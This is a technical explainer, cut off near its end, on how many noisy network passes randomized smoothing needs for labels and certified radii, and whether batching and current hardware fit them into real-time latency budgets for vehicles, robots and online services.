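# Latency of randomized smoothing in real-time and interactive systems

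## What does randomized smoothing run each time it answers?

Randomized smoothing makes an existing neural network classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. For each input, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common prediction. The method is slow because every copy requires a separate run of the network. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, write that this sampling "undermines its use in real-time systems", and they name autonomous driving and speech recognition among the applications that need fast answers.

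For an image that a network labels correctly, an attacker can usually find an adversarial perturbation, which is a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network return a different label. Researchers have proposed many training methods as a defence, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certificate is meant to end that cycle by guaranteeing mathematically that no change below a stated size can alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses.

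Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first derived such a guarantee from noise, using tools from differential privacy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the version in general use in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They proved a larger radius for the same votes and specified the two sampling procedures that most later work starts from. *Position* (2025), a critical review of certified robustness, still describes this line of certificates as the best-performing.

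### The two classifiers

The base classifier, f, is the ordinary network. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f is most likely to give once Gaussian noise has landed on the input:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here x is the input, for example the pixel values of a photograph. ε is a list of random numbers of the same length, each drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and argmax_c picks the label c with the highest probability. The standard deviation σ is the noise level, which the operator sets once for all inputs. More noise allows guarantees against larger perturbations but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards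 against and can be pictured as drowning them out. Because the base classifier has to label noisy inputs, its developers normally train it on noisy images.

One run of f on one noisy copy is a noisy pass, and n is the number of passes per input.

### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy pass returns the most likely label. If p_A is above one half, g returns the same label for every input closer to x than

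R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the input values. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a given point, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the point for a given share, measured in standard deviations. Half of the curve lies left of zero, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and a label predicted in exactly half of the passes has a radius of zero. Nine tenths of the curve lies left of 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length could move one value by about 163 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or a hundred values by about 16 steps each.

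A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the shifted cloud overlaps with the old one, so the top label cannot lose all its votes at once. Cohen and colleagues derived the formula by finding the worst base classifier that is still consistent with the known p_A. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. For it, a perturbation of length d lowers the top label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the passes on the original label. At 0.64 the worst case reaches 50%, and beyond that another label can win.

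The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up label, p_B, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, produces the shorter formula. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the full theorem is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from these probabilities alone.

All of this assumes that p_A is known. For a linear classifier with two classes, p_A can be calculated exactly, because the boundary is flat and a textbook formula gives the share of the noise on each side. The certified radius then equals the exact distance from the input to the boundary. A deep network divides its input space in ways that no usable formula describes, and for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels that space has 150,528 dimensions. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which is why it applies to networks too large for the other certification methods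 of 2019, but this also leaves the operator with no knowledge of f's structure to exploit. The operator therefore has to run the network on noisy copies of the input and count its answers. As Park and colleagues point out, the count starts again from zero for every new input.

An operator can therefore never compute g(x) or R exactly, and uses estimates that are correct with a chosen probability. Cohen and colleagues gave one procedure for estimating the label and another for estimating both the label and its radius.

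### Sampled prediction: PREDICT

PREDICT takes the input, the noise level, a number of passes n and a failure probability α. It runs n noisy passes, counts the votes for each label and takes the two highest counts, n_A and n_B. Then it applies a two-sided binomial test, which computes the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction, if each of the n_A + n_B votes were equally likely to go to either label. If that chance is α or less, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains, returning no label.

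With n = 100, α = 0.001 and all votes on two labels, randomized smoothing returns an answer only if one label gets at least 67 votes.

Comparing only the top two labels is valid, even though the votes determine which two are compared and ImageNet has 998 others that might have come out on top. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) proves that a two-sided test of the winner against the runner-up needs no further correction, however many candidates there are. A one-sided test would be too lenient, because the leader in a sample is ahead of the runner-up by definition. In the paper's example, a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, the leading candidate had roughly 276 votes and the next had 214, which gives a p-value of 0.006. The lead is significant at the 5% level usual in social science, but PREDICT at α = 0.001 would abstain on the same votes.

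PREDICT is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − α, to return g(x) or abstain. At α = 0.001, a thousand calls will on average contain at most one label that differs from the smoothed classifier's. The guarantee covers only agreement with g, which can itself misclassify the image. In the ImageNet test of Cohen and colleagues, with σ = 0.25 and n = 100, PREDICT returned the true label for 65% of images, abstained on 12%, and returned g's incorrect label for the other 23%. They could not compute g(x) exactly, so they used the majority label over 100,000 passes instead. PREDICT also returns no radius, and an attacker can provoke abstentions with perturbations slightly smaller than g's true radius.

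### Certification: CERTIFY

CERTIFY needs a number as well as a winner, and it draws two separate samples to get them:

1. Run a small number of noisy passes, n₀, and note the label with the most votes. Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100.
2. Set those votes aside, run n fresh passes and count how many return the noted label. They used n = 100,000.
3. From that count, compute a one-sided lower bound on p_A, a number that exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α. They used the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 for bounding an unknown success rate.
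4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh votes matter because the label that wins a sample has, more often than not, received a slightly larger share of the votes than its true probability. Reusing those votes to compute the bound could make both the bound and the radius too large. The small sample may also pick the wrong label. That label's true probability is then at most one half, so the large sample will almost always lead to an abstention. The operator will have wasted 100,000 passes, but the chance of a false certificate stays within α.

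In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5, suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 passes agree. At α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.897 and the radius is about 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. Sampling uncertainty barely reduces the radius with this many passes but reduces it considerably with few, and n limits the radius even when every pass agrees. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input as the typical requirement for tight bounds.

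With probability at least 1 − α, any radius CERTIFY returns is valid, meaning g gives the returned label to every input within that distance of x. The α accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample of noise. A valid radius covers every perturbation within it, including those no known attack produces.

PREDICT can return a label for an input on which CERTIFY abstains. Suppose 45% of the noisy passes return one label, 30% a second and 25% a third. Given enough passes, PREDICT returns the first label because it is clearly ahead of the second. CERTIFY will almost always abstain, however many passes it runs, because it counts all the other labels as a single rival, and 45% is less than half. Cohen and colleagues accepted this because the passes that don't return the top label usually do return the same runner-up.

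### What the passes cost in 2019

Cohen and colleagues published timings along with the procedures. They ran certification for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. They did not name the card next to the ImageNet figures, but Park and colleagues take the ImageNet certification time to be for the same card model. The last column is the time divided by the number of passes.

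| Procedure | Data | Base classifier | Passes (n) | Time per image | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | CIFAR-10 | 110-layer residual network | 100,000 | 15 s | 0.15 ms |
| CERTIFY | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 110 s | 1.1 ms |
| PREDICT | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.15 s | 1.5 ms |
| PREDICT | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 15 s | 1.5 ms |

These figures are historical and don't reflect the speed of current hardware, but they show that nearly all the time goes to passes through the network. A pass through ResNet-50 took between one and two milliseconds under either procedure, and the statistics at the end (one binomial test or one interval) take negligible time compared with thousands of passes. At 110 seconds per image, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours on one card. Cohen and colleagues certified every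 hundredth image instead.

In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) use "prediction" for obtaining only the label and "certification" for obtaining the label and a radius. They describe PREDICT as needing much less computation, a saving that comes entirely from a smaller n. To get precise accuracy figures for their own system, they also ran prediction with 100,000 passes. Certifying and predicting 500 ImageNet images then took about 23.8 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti, or nearly three minutes per image.

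Whether such times are acceptable depends on whether a system needs low latency, high throughput or low tail latency. Latency is the delay between an input's arrival and its answer. Throughput is the number of inputs finished per second, and *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), an industry standard for comparing hardware, uses it for offline work, where nobody is waiting. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest answers. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) judges driving perception by the delay that 99.9% of answers stay within, because emergencies call for action within milliseconds. Ten cards that certify ten different images have ten times the throughput of one card, but each image still takes 110 seconds.

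A vehicle or an online service needs a label for every input, but it may not need a certified radius for every input. On ImageNet in 2019, computing a label from 100 passes took 0.15 seconds, while computing a label and a radius from 100,000 passes took 110 seconds, more than 700 times as long. A faster GPU shortens both times, but the certificate still takes 1,000 times as many passes as the label alone.

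## How many noisy passes does an answer or a certificate need?

Cohen and colleagues used 100 passes for a quick label and 100,000 for a certificate, but fewer can be enough. At α = 0.001, randomized smoothing can return a label after eleven passes. It can also issue a certificate after about that many, but the certified radius is practically zero at first and grows slowly with more passes.

### The smallest possible vote

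Suppose that every pass returns the same label. If two labels were equally likely, n passes would all agree on one of them with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, and PREDICT returns the label when that figure is no larger than α. At α = 0.001, ten votes are too few and eleven are enough:

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00195

2 × (1/2)¹¹ ≈ 0.00098

CERTIFY needs only ten unanimous votes in its main sample, because its one-sided bound involves no doubling. If a pass returns the label with probability p, then n passes all return it with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = α, or α^(1/n). Nine unanimous votes give 0.001^(1/9) ≈ 0.464, which is below one half, so CERTIFY abstains. Ten give 0.001^(1/10) ≈ 0.501, and CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.003σ. At σ = 0.5, this radius is less than half a brightness step in a single pixel value. CERTIFY also needs at least one earlier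 pass to choose the label, so its minimum total is also eleven.

Dissenting votes raise the minimum. With one dissenter PREDICT needs 15 passes, and with two it needs 19.

A stricter α requires few extra passes by comparison. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour, and at α = 0.001 up to 36 of the returned labels, on average, could differ from the smoothed classifier's. Setting α to 1/36,000 would reduce that limit to one an hour and raise the minimum from 11 unanimous votes to 17.

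### Close votes and abstentions

The lead that PREDICT requires, as a share of the votes, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With two labels, the winner needs 67% of the votes at n = 100, about 55% at 1,000 and about 52% at 10,000. Halving the gap between the two labels' probabilities therefore quadruples the number of passes needed. If the base classifier splits 60 to 40 between two labels, PREDICT needs about 270 passes for an even chance of returning an answer. A 55 to 45 split takes about 1,080 passes, and a 51 to 49 split about 27,000.

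Few ordinary photographs are that contested. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues recorded these results:

| Passes (n) | True label | Wrong label | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of passes from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points. Four of those points became correct labels and seven became incorrect ones, because most of the abstentions at n = 100 were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. If only labels are needed, using 100 passes therefore loses little accuracy on unattacked images. But a system that must act on every frame needs a fallback for the 12% of images without an answer.

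### The ceiling on the certified radius

For a certificate, n matters even when the votes are unanimous. The bound α^(1/n) is the highest that n votes can support, so no input can receive a radius larger than

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

CERTIFY would return this number even if the smoothed classifier were constant everywhere and so had an infinite true radius. The table gives this ceiling at α = 0.001. For comparison, its last column shows the radius for an input on which exactly 90% of the passes agree.

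| Passes (n) | Bound on p_A if unanimous | Ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Radius at σ = 0.5 if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 0.0015 | abstains |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 0.63 |

Each tenfold increase in passes raises the ceiling on the radius by less: 0.96σ, then 0.74σ, then 0.61σ. After n unanimous votes, the largest share of dissenting passes that CERTIFY cannot rule out is about 6.9/n (6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1/α), so ten times as many passes make that share ten times smaller. The radius is the distance from the centre of the bell curve at which the remaining tail has this share, and the tail thins out faster further from the centre. Cutting the tail to a tenth takes a step of almost one standard deviation near 2 standard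 deviations, but only 0.6 near 3.5. Cohen and colleagues say a 4σ radius needs roughly 100,000 passes, but their formula gives about 218,000.

For a contested input on which 90% of the passes agree, the true radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.64, and 1,000 passes already certify a radius of 0.56. Passes beyond 1,000 mainly help inputs on which the base classifier almost never changes its label.

An operator who can run only a few passes can increase the largest radius they certify by raising σ, but this lowers accuracy. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes at least 301 unanimous passes at σ = 0.25, 40 at σ = 0.5 and 19 at σ = 1.

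Lowering α has a modest effect here too. With 1,000 passes, lowering it to one in a million reduces the ceiling from 2.46σ to 2.21σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that their ImageNet results changed little with α.

### What fewer passes cost on average

A real test set mixes unanimous inputs with contested ones, so an operator cannot tell from the ceiling alone how much protection is lost with a smaller n. Seferis, Kollias and Burton (2023) reported in a workshop paper, *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?*, that the average radius fell by a "not too large" amount when they cut the number of passes by a factor of 100 or more. They suggested that this might make real-time certification possible "under suitable settings".

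Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency*, developed the claim into a formula and tested it. According to the formula, n passes retain the following share of the average radius that unlimited passes would give:

1 − Θz_α/√n

Here z_α is Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), which is 3.29 at α = 0.001. The factor Θ depends on how p_A varies across the inputs. It is 1.64 if p_A lies between 0.8 and 1 for nearly all inputs, and 2 if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With Θ = 1.64, 100 passes retain 46% of the radius, 1,000 retain 83% and 10,000 retain 95%, regardless of the noise level.

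To derive this, Seferis and colleagues first replaced the Clopper–Pearson bound with a normal approximation. The estimate of p_A then falls below the true value by about z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), which is where the square root of n comes from. They next replaced Φ⁻¹ with Haim Shore's simpler 1982 expression, which is made of powers, and kept only the first-order terms. The resulting ratio multiplies z_α/√n by a factor that depends on p_A, but they treated this factor as nearly constant for p_A above 0.8.

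That last step is rough, since their own expression gives a factor of 1.35 at p_A = 0.9, 1.59 at 0.99 and 2.78 at 0.999. The first-order expansion also requires n to exceed about 10.8 × p_A/(1 − p_A), which is about 100 passes at p_A = 0.9 but more than 1,000 at 0.99, and many inputs have a p_A at least that high. However, CERTIFY's one-sided bound needs a z_α of only 3.09, so using 3.29 slightly overstates the loss. Because the errors go in both directions, the formula's value depends on how well it fits measurements.

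The team made those measurements on seven classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had released, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They ran certification at α = 0.001 on every twentieth CIFAR-10 test image and every hundredth ImageNet image, with n between 25 and 10,000. Their procedure, as printed, chooses the label and computes the bound from the same votes, so CERTIFY's separate selection sample would add to the numbers below. The first three columns of results are the average radii they measured, and the last two follow from them.

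| Data | σ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Loss from 10,000 to 1,000 | Loss from 10,000 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 | 19% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 | 17% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 14% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 | 13% | 45% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 | 30% | 56% |
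| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 | 18% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 | 24% | 51% |

With Θ = 1.64, the formula predicts a loss of 12% for the tenfold cut and 51% for the hundredfold cut. It fits CIFAR-10 fairly well but underestimates the tenfold loss on ImageNet. Very confident predictions may explain part of the gap, since an input with unanimous votes loses 23% of its radius when the passes drop from 10,000 to 1,000.

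The lowest ImageNet loss, 18% at σ = 0.5, also looks doubtful. Between 500 and 1,000 passes, the average radius in that row rises by 28%, from 0.471 to 0.602, while in every other row it rises by about 10%. If it had risen by 10% there too, the loss from cutting the number of passes tenfold would be close to 30%.

The certified radius shrinks quickly below 100 passes. At σ = 0.5, the average radius with 25 passes was 24% of the average with 10,000 passes on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet.

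### Does a hundredfold saving cost only a fifth of the radius?

In the title of their 2024 paper, Seferis and colleagues claim a hundredfold saving, and in the abstract they write that using "one or two orders of magnitude" fewer passes usually reduces the radius by about 20%. Their measurements show a reduction of roughly 20% with ten times fewer passes and about half with a hundred times fewer, and they state the latter figure in the body of the paper.

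The claim can be read more favourably as a hundredfold cut from the customary 100,000 passes to 1,000, for which the formula predicts a loss of 16% to 19%. However, the published averages only go up to 10,000 passes, and they already fall by 13% to 30% between 10,000 and 1,000. The loss from 100,000 would be at least as large. For inputs with unanimous votes, the cut from 100,000 to 10,000 takes another 16% off the radius.

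A second claim has the same problem. Seferis and colleagues write that on ImageNet, cutting the number of passes from 100,000 to 100 reduces the average radius by "merely 50%". Their table shows losses of 51% to 56% when the number is cut from 10,000 to 100, so the loss from 100,000 should be larger.

Certified accuracy at the radius an operator cares about can also fall to zero without the average radius showing it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that CERTIFY labels correctly with a radius of at least a chosen threshold. At σ = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet with 100,000 passes. With 100 passes, the largest radius CERTIFY can return at that noise level is 0.375, so the certified accuracy at 0.5 is zero. The average radius at σ = 0.25 drops by only a little over half between 10,000 and 100 passes.

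Seferis and colleagues derived a separate limit on the loss of certified accuracy, z_α/√n, which is 33 percentage points at n = 100 and 10 points at n = 1,000. The limit assumes that p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the inputs. On real data, p_A is close to 1 for most inputs, and the drop from 49% to zero exceeds the limit, but the losses they measured stayed below it when averaged over many thresholds.

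An operator with a fixed threshold therefore needs at least the smallest n whose ceiling reaches that threshold, and more for inputs where the passes don't all give the same answer. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, questions whether the usual 100,000 passes per input are necessary. One way to use fewer is to stop early on easy inputs.

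### The same scaling in vision-language models

The time each pass takes matters more when the base model is large. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied randomized smoothing to models that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. Because the answers are free text, the researchers had a second language model label each one harmful or harmless, then counted the votes for each label. They added noise only to the image.

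They tested LLaVA 1.6, an openly available model, on a published set of harmful prompts at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The average radius with 100 passes was about 60% of the average with 1,000 and about 50% of the average with 10,000. These figures imply that cutting the number of passes from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by about 17%, which is within the range measured on CIFAR-10. The pattern also held at two other noise levels and for a second model, Llama 3.2. With few passes, the measured radii were somewhat larger than the formula predicts.

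Seferis and colleagues kept the formula with Θ = 1.64 but loosened its assumptions. The values of p_A no longer have to be evenly spread, and they can go as low as 0.7 instead of 0.8. The first change is sound, and the 2024 proof already included the observation that the shape of the distribution did not matter in this case. The second makes the approximation less accurate, because the underlying expression gives a factor of 2.5 at p_A = 0.7. In the abstract, they still say that two to three orders of magnitude fewer passes suffice with "minimal loss", although they measured a loss of half the radius with a hundredfold reduction.

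The loss in certified accuracy was smaller. Averaged over all thresholds, certified accuracy with 80 to 100 passes was around 10% lower relative to 1,000 passes and about 15% lower relative to 10,000. A content filter that has to withstand only small image changes could therefore keep most of its certificates with 100 passes, if its threshold is well below 1.50σ.

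## Can batching fit the passes into the time that vehicles, robots and online services allow?

A well-optimised graphics processor (GPU) with no other work can run a hundred noisy passes over a small image in the time between two camera frames. A certificate requires 100,000 passes, which is too many for a vehicle's computer to run in that time. In a data centre, they would occupy a group of GPUs for every image.

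### The time limits

MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, publishes limits for vehicles and online services. In the 2025 vehicle benchmark, Shojaei and colleagues feed images to the chip at a fixed rate. Two of the tasks, drawing boxes around objects and labelling every pixel, run at 15 images a second. The third, locating objects in three dimensions from six cameras, runs at 12. To finish each frame before the next one arrives, the chip has 67 milliseconds in the first two tasks and 83 in the third.

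Shojaei and colleagues based these limits on hardware and data rather than on stopping distances. They chose 15 images a second because they considered it achievable for images of that size, and 12 because nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, uses that rate. By their 99.9% measure, a chip that only just meets the 67 ms limit at 15 images a second is late on one image in 1,000, or about once every 67 seconds.

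The time a robot has to compute each label depends on how often its controller needs a new one. At ten labels a second, it has 100 ms for each, and at fifty it has 20 ms.

Online services can have less time than vehicles. MLPerf's server test sends single images at irregular intervals, and for ResNet-50 it requires 99% of answers to arrive within 15 ms. NVIDIA described that limit in 2019, and Dell Technologies listed the same figure for version 2.1 of the benchmark, from 2022. An early draft of the MLPerf rules allowed 10 to 100 ms for vision models.

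Language models have much longer time limits. For Llama 3.1 405B, Signal65's *MLPerf Inference v5.0* gives limits of 6 seconds for the first token (a word or part of a word) and 175 ms for each token after that. A smaller language model, Llama 2 70B, overtook ResNet-50 as MLPerf's most submitted workload in April 2025, according to AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025).

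| Use | Basis of the limit | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Online image classification | MLPerf server test, 99% of answers | 15 ms |
| Robot control at 50 labels a second | Arithmetic | 20 ms |
| Boxes or pixel labels from one vehicle camera | MLPerf Automotive, 15 images a second | 67 ms |
| Objects in 3D from six vehicle cameras | MLPerf Automotive, 12 frames a second | 83 ms |
| First token from a very large language model | MLPerf server test, 99% of answers | 6 s |

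### How batching works

No noisy copy depends on another, so a GPU can process many of them together. The software stacks the copies into a batch, and each layer of the network processes the whole batch before the next layer starts. One small image keeps only part of the chip busy, so the first few extra copies take almost no extra time. Once the batch fills the chip, every further copy adds its full share. The delay is then roughly

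T(n) ≈ T₀ + n/S

A budget of B seconds allows about S × (B − T₀) passes, where S is the throughput of the full chip in passes per second and T₀ is a fixed overhead. This overhead includes moving the image to the chip and starting each layer.

The published timings do not determine the overhead T₀. If time grows linearly with the number of passes, the 2019 ImageNet timings of Cohen and colleagues for 100 and 100,000 passes imply an overhead of about 40 ms, but their timings for 100 and 10,000 passes imply none. With 40 ms of overhead, a 100 ms budget would allow 54 passes on their hardware instead of 90.

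Very large batches don't seem to make ResNet-50 faster. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) ran 10,000 passes per ImageNet image in batches of 100 on one Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. This took 8.65 seconds per image, or 0.87 ms per pass. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) used batches of 2,000 on four V100s, and each pass took an average of about 1.08 ms of one GPU's time. The two teams ran different software, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a batch of 100 appears to be enough to use a V100 fully.

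Batching helps less on a busy server because online services already fill their batches with requests from different users. NVIDIA calls collecting as many requests as the latency limit allows one of the keys to the server test. With randomized smoothing, the noisy copies of one request fill the batch. That request doesn't have to wait for others, but it takes their places. At n = 100, a server that was already full can answer only a hundredth as many users. The same applies to a language model that answers questions about images, because it has to write a separate answer for each of the hundred noisy copies.

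### From 2019 to current chips

At the 2019 rate of 1.1 ms per pass, about 90 passes fit into 100 ms. Six years later, Hong and colleagues timed standard randomized smoothing as the baseline for a new method. Across 500 ImageNet images, 100,000 passes took an average of 27.09 seconds, or about 370 passes per 100 ms. Nearly all of the improvement comes from using four V100 cards, each of which ran about 920 passes a second, compared with 909 for the single card in 2019.

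In 2019, NVIDIA reported much faster runs on MLPerf's offline test, in which the chip has all the images from the start. A 70-watt chip ran ResNet-50 on 5,622 images a second, and a 280-watt chip on 16,563. The table uses these rates to show how many passes fit in each time budget, with the overhead T₀ set to zero.

| Hardware and year of the measurement | Passes per second | In 15 ms | In 67 ms | In 100 ms | Time for 100,000 |
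|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer card, research code (2019) | 909 | 13 | 60 | 90 | 110 s |
| One V100, research code (2022) | 1,156 | 17 | 77 | 115 | 87 s |
| Four V100s, research code (2025) | 3,691 | 55 | 246 | 369 | 27 s |
| One 70 W chip, benchmark (2019) | 5,622 | 84 | 374 | 562 | 18 s |
| One 280 W chip, benchmark (2019) | 16,563 | 248 | 1,104 | 1,656 | 6 s |

The benchmark rows are optimistic bounds. Entrants tune their software for one chip and one network, and they may use low-precision arithmetic as long as the network keeps 99% of its 32-bit accuracy. They also do not add noise or count votes. Throughput falls further when requests arrive one by one under a latency limit. MLCommons advises testers to expect around 80% of the offline rate in the server test, and less than 50% on some systems. NVIDIA's two chips lost only 8% and 9%.

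For newer chips, a rough bound follows from the rated peak, which manufacturers give in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). Shojaei and colleagues put the range for vehicle chips at 5 to 1,000 TOPS. One ResNet-50 pass over a 224 × 224 image takes about 8.2 billion operations, counting additions and multiplications separately. But no network keeps a chip at its peak. NVIDIA's 70-watt T4 has a rated peak of 130 TOPS for 8-bit arithmetic, and the benchmark result used about 35% of it. The next table applies the same share to other chips. The last row corresponds roughly to NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022.

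| Rated peak | Passes in 100 ms at full peak | Passes in 100 ms at 35% | Time for 100,000 at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 TOPS | 60 | 21 | 470 s |
| 1,000 TOPS | 12,200 | 4,300 | 2.3 s |
| 2,000 TOPS | 24,400 | 8,500 | 1.2 s |

These figures are estimates, and the share of the peak that a network can use differs from chip to chip. They suggest that a strong vehicle chip has ample computing power for sampled prediction on one small image. Computing a certificate in 100 ms would take a sustained 8,200 TOPS, more than eight times the rated peak of the largest vehicle chips. A data centre could reach that rate by spreading the passes over about twelve GPUs of the 2,000-TOPS class, so whether an online service can certify each input as it arrives depends mostly on cost.

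### Vehicle images are larger

ImageNet timings understate how long driving systems would take, because driving images have far more pixels. In two of the three tasks set by Shojaei and colleagues, the network receives a single image of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, 165 times as many as in a 224 × 224 image. The work in ResNet-50's main layers grows in proportion. One pass of a full ResNet-50 over such an image in 67 ms would take about 20 TOPS of sustained work, so a hundred passes in the same time would take about 2,000 TOPS for one camera, twice the peak of the largest vehicle chips.

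Memory also limits the batch size. ResNet-50's first layer turns a 224 × 224 image into about 800,000 numbers, or 3.2 MB at 32 bits each. A batch of 2,000 copies needs 6.4 GB for that layer's output, which fits on the 32 GB cards that Hong and colleagues used. All 100,000 copies would need 320 GB, so the software has to run them in successive batches, which adds little time if each batch uses the chip fully. For a 3,840 × 2,160 image, however, the first layer's output takes 0.53 GB per copy, so even a hundred copies need 53 GB, more than one of those cards holds.

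An operator can avoid most of this by cropping the image to one object, such as a traffic sign, and shrinking the crop to 224 × 224 pixels. The ImageNet figures then apply, but randomized smoothing protects only the label given to the crop. An attacker can still target the network that selects the crop.

### Keeping up with several cameras

When images keep arriving, a chip must keep up with them as well as process each one quickly. Vehicle sensors deliver frames at a fixed rate, as MLCommons notes in explaining its choice of test for driving. If a chip takes longer to process each frame than the interval between frames, a queue builds up and delays grow until the system drops frames. Earlier versions of MLPerf tested for this directly by sending a new query at every interval, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. If the chip was still working on the previous query, the test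 dropped the new one and counted it as overtime.

Eight cameras at 30 frames a second produce 240 images a second. Smoothing them takes 24,000 passes a second at n = 100 and 24 million at n = 100,000. One shared processor has 4.2 ms for each image, even if the vehicle can wait 100 ms for the answer. In 4.2 ms, the consumer card of 2019 runs three passes, the four V100s run 15 and the 280-watt benchmark chip runs 69. PREDICT needs at least eleven unanimous votes to return a label at α = 0.001, so the consumer card could never return one with three passes.

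On small images, 24,000 passes a second take about 200 TOPS of sustained work. A 1,000-TOPS chip running at 35% of peak delivers 350 TOPS, so the passes would use more than half of its working capacity. The vehicle's other networks would have to share the rest, and their load is already heavy because driving systems combine several cameras with radar and laser scanners. Shojaei and colleagues add that meeting functional safety requirements reduces performance somewhat. They also cite lifespans of 9 to 23 years for passenger vehicles, so an operator may have to run new software on an old chip.

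Power is another limit. NVIDIA's 70-watt benchmark chip uses about 12 millijoules per pass if it draws its full rated power. At that rate, eight cameras would need about 300 watts at n = 100 and 300 kilowatts at n = 100,000. Vehicle chips draw tens to hundreds of watts in total. Newer hardware uses less energy per pass, but the 300 kilowatts would have to fall about a thousandfold to fit within that range.

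### Splitting the passes across chips

Each chip can run its own share of the noisy copies and send back only the votes. With k equal chips, the delay becomes T₀ + n/(kS), but the total work and energy stay the same, and the overhead T₀ doesn't shrink. At the 2019 rate, finishing 100,000 passes in 100 ms would take 1,100 cards.

Splitting also makes late answers more common, because the vote is complete only when the slowest chip finishes. If each of four chips meets the deadline 99.9% of the time, and their delays are unrelated, all four meet it only 99.6% of the time. The operator can reduce this problem by counting only the votes that arrive by the deadline and using that smaller n in the test or the bound. This is valid as long as a vote's delay is unrelated to its label.

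### Reusing the noise

An operator could also draw the n noise patterns once and add the same ones to every image. Voráček and Hein did this to speed up a safer but slower way of generating noise. They showed that rounding in computer arithmetic can invalidate certificates. In their example, CERTIFY-style sampling returned a radius of 1.26 around one input although the label changed at a distance of 0.82. Their safer method draws each noisy pixel directly as a whole number, using random integers and exact precomputed thresholds.

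They timed three approaches on one V100, with 100,000 passes per image for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet:

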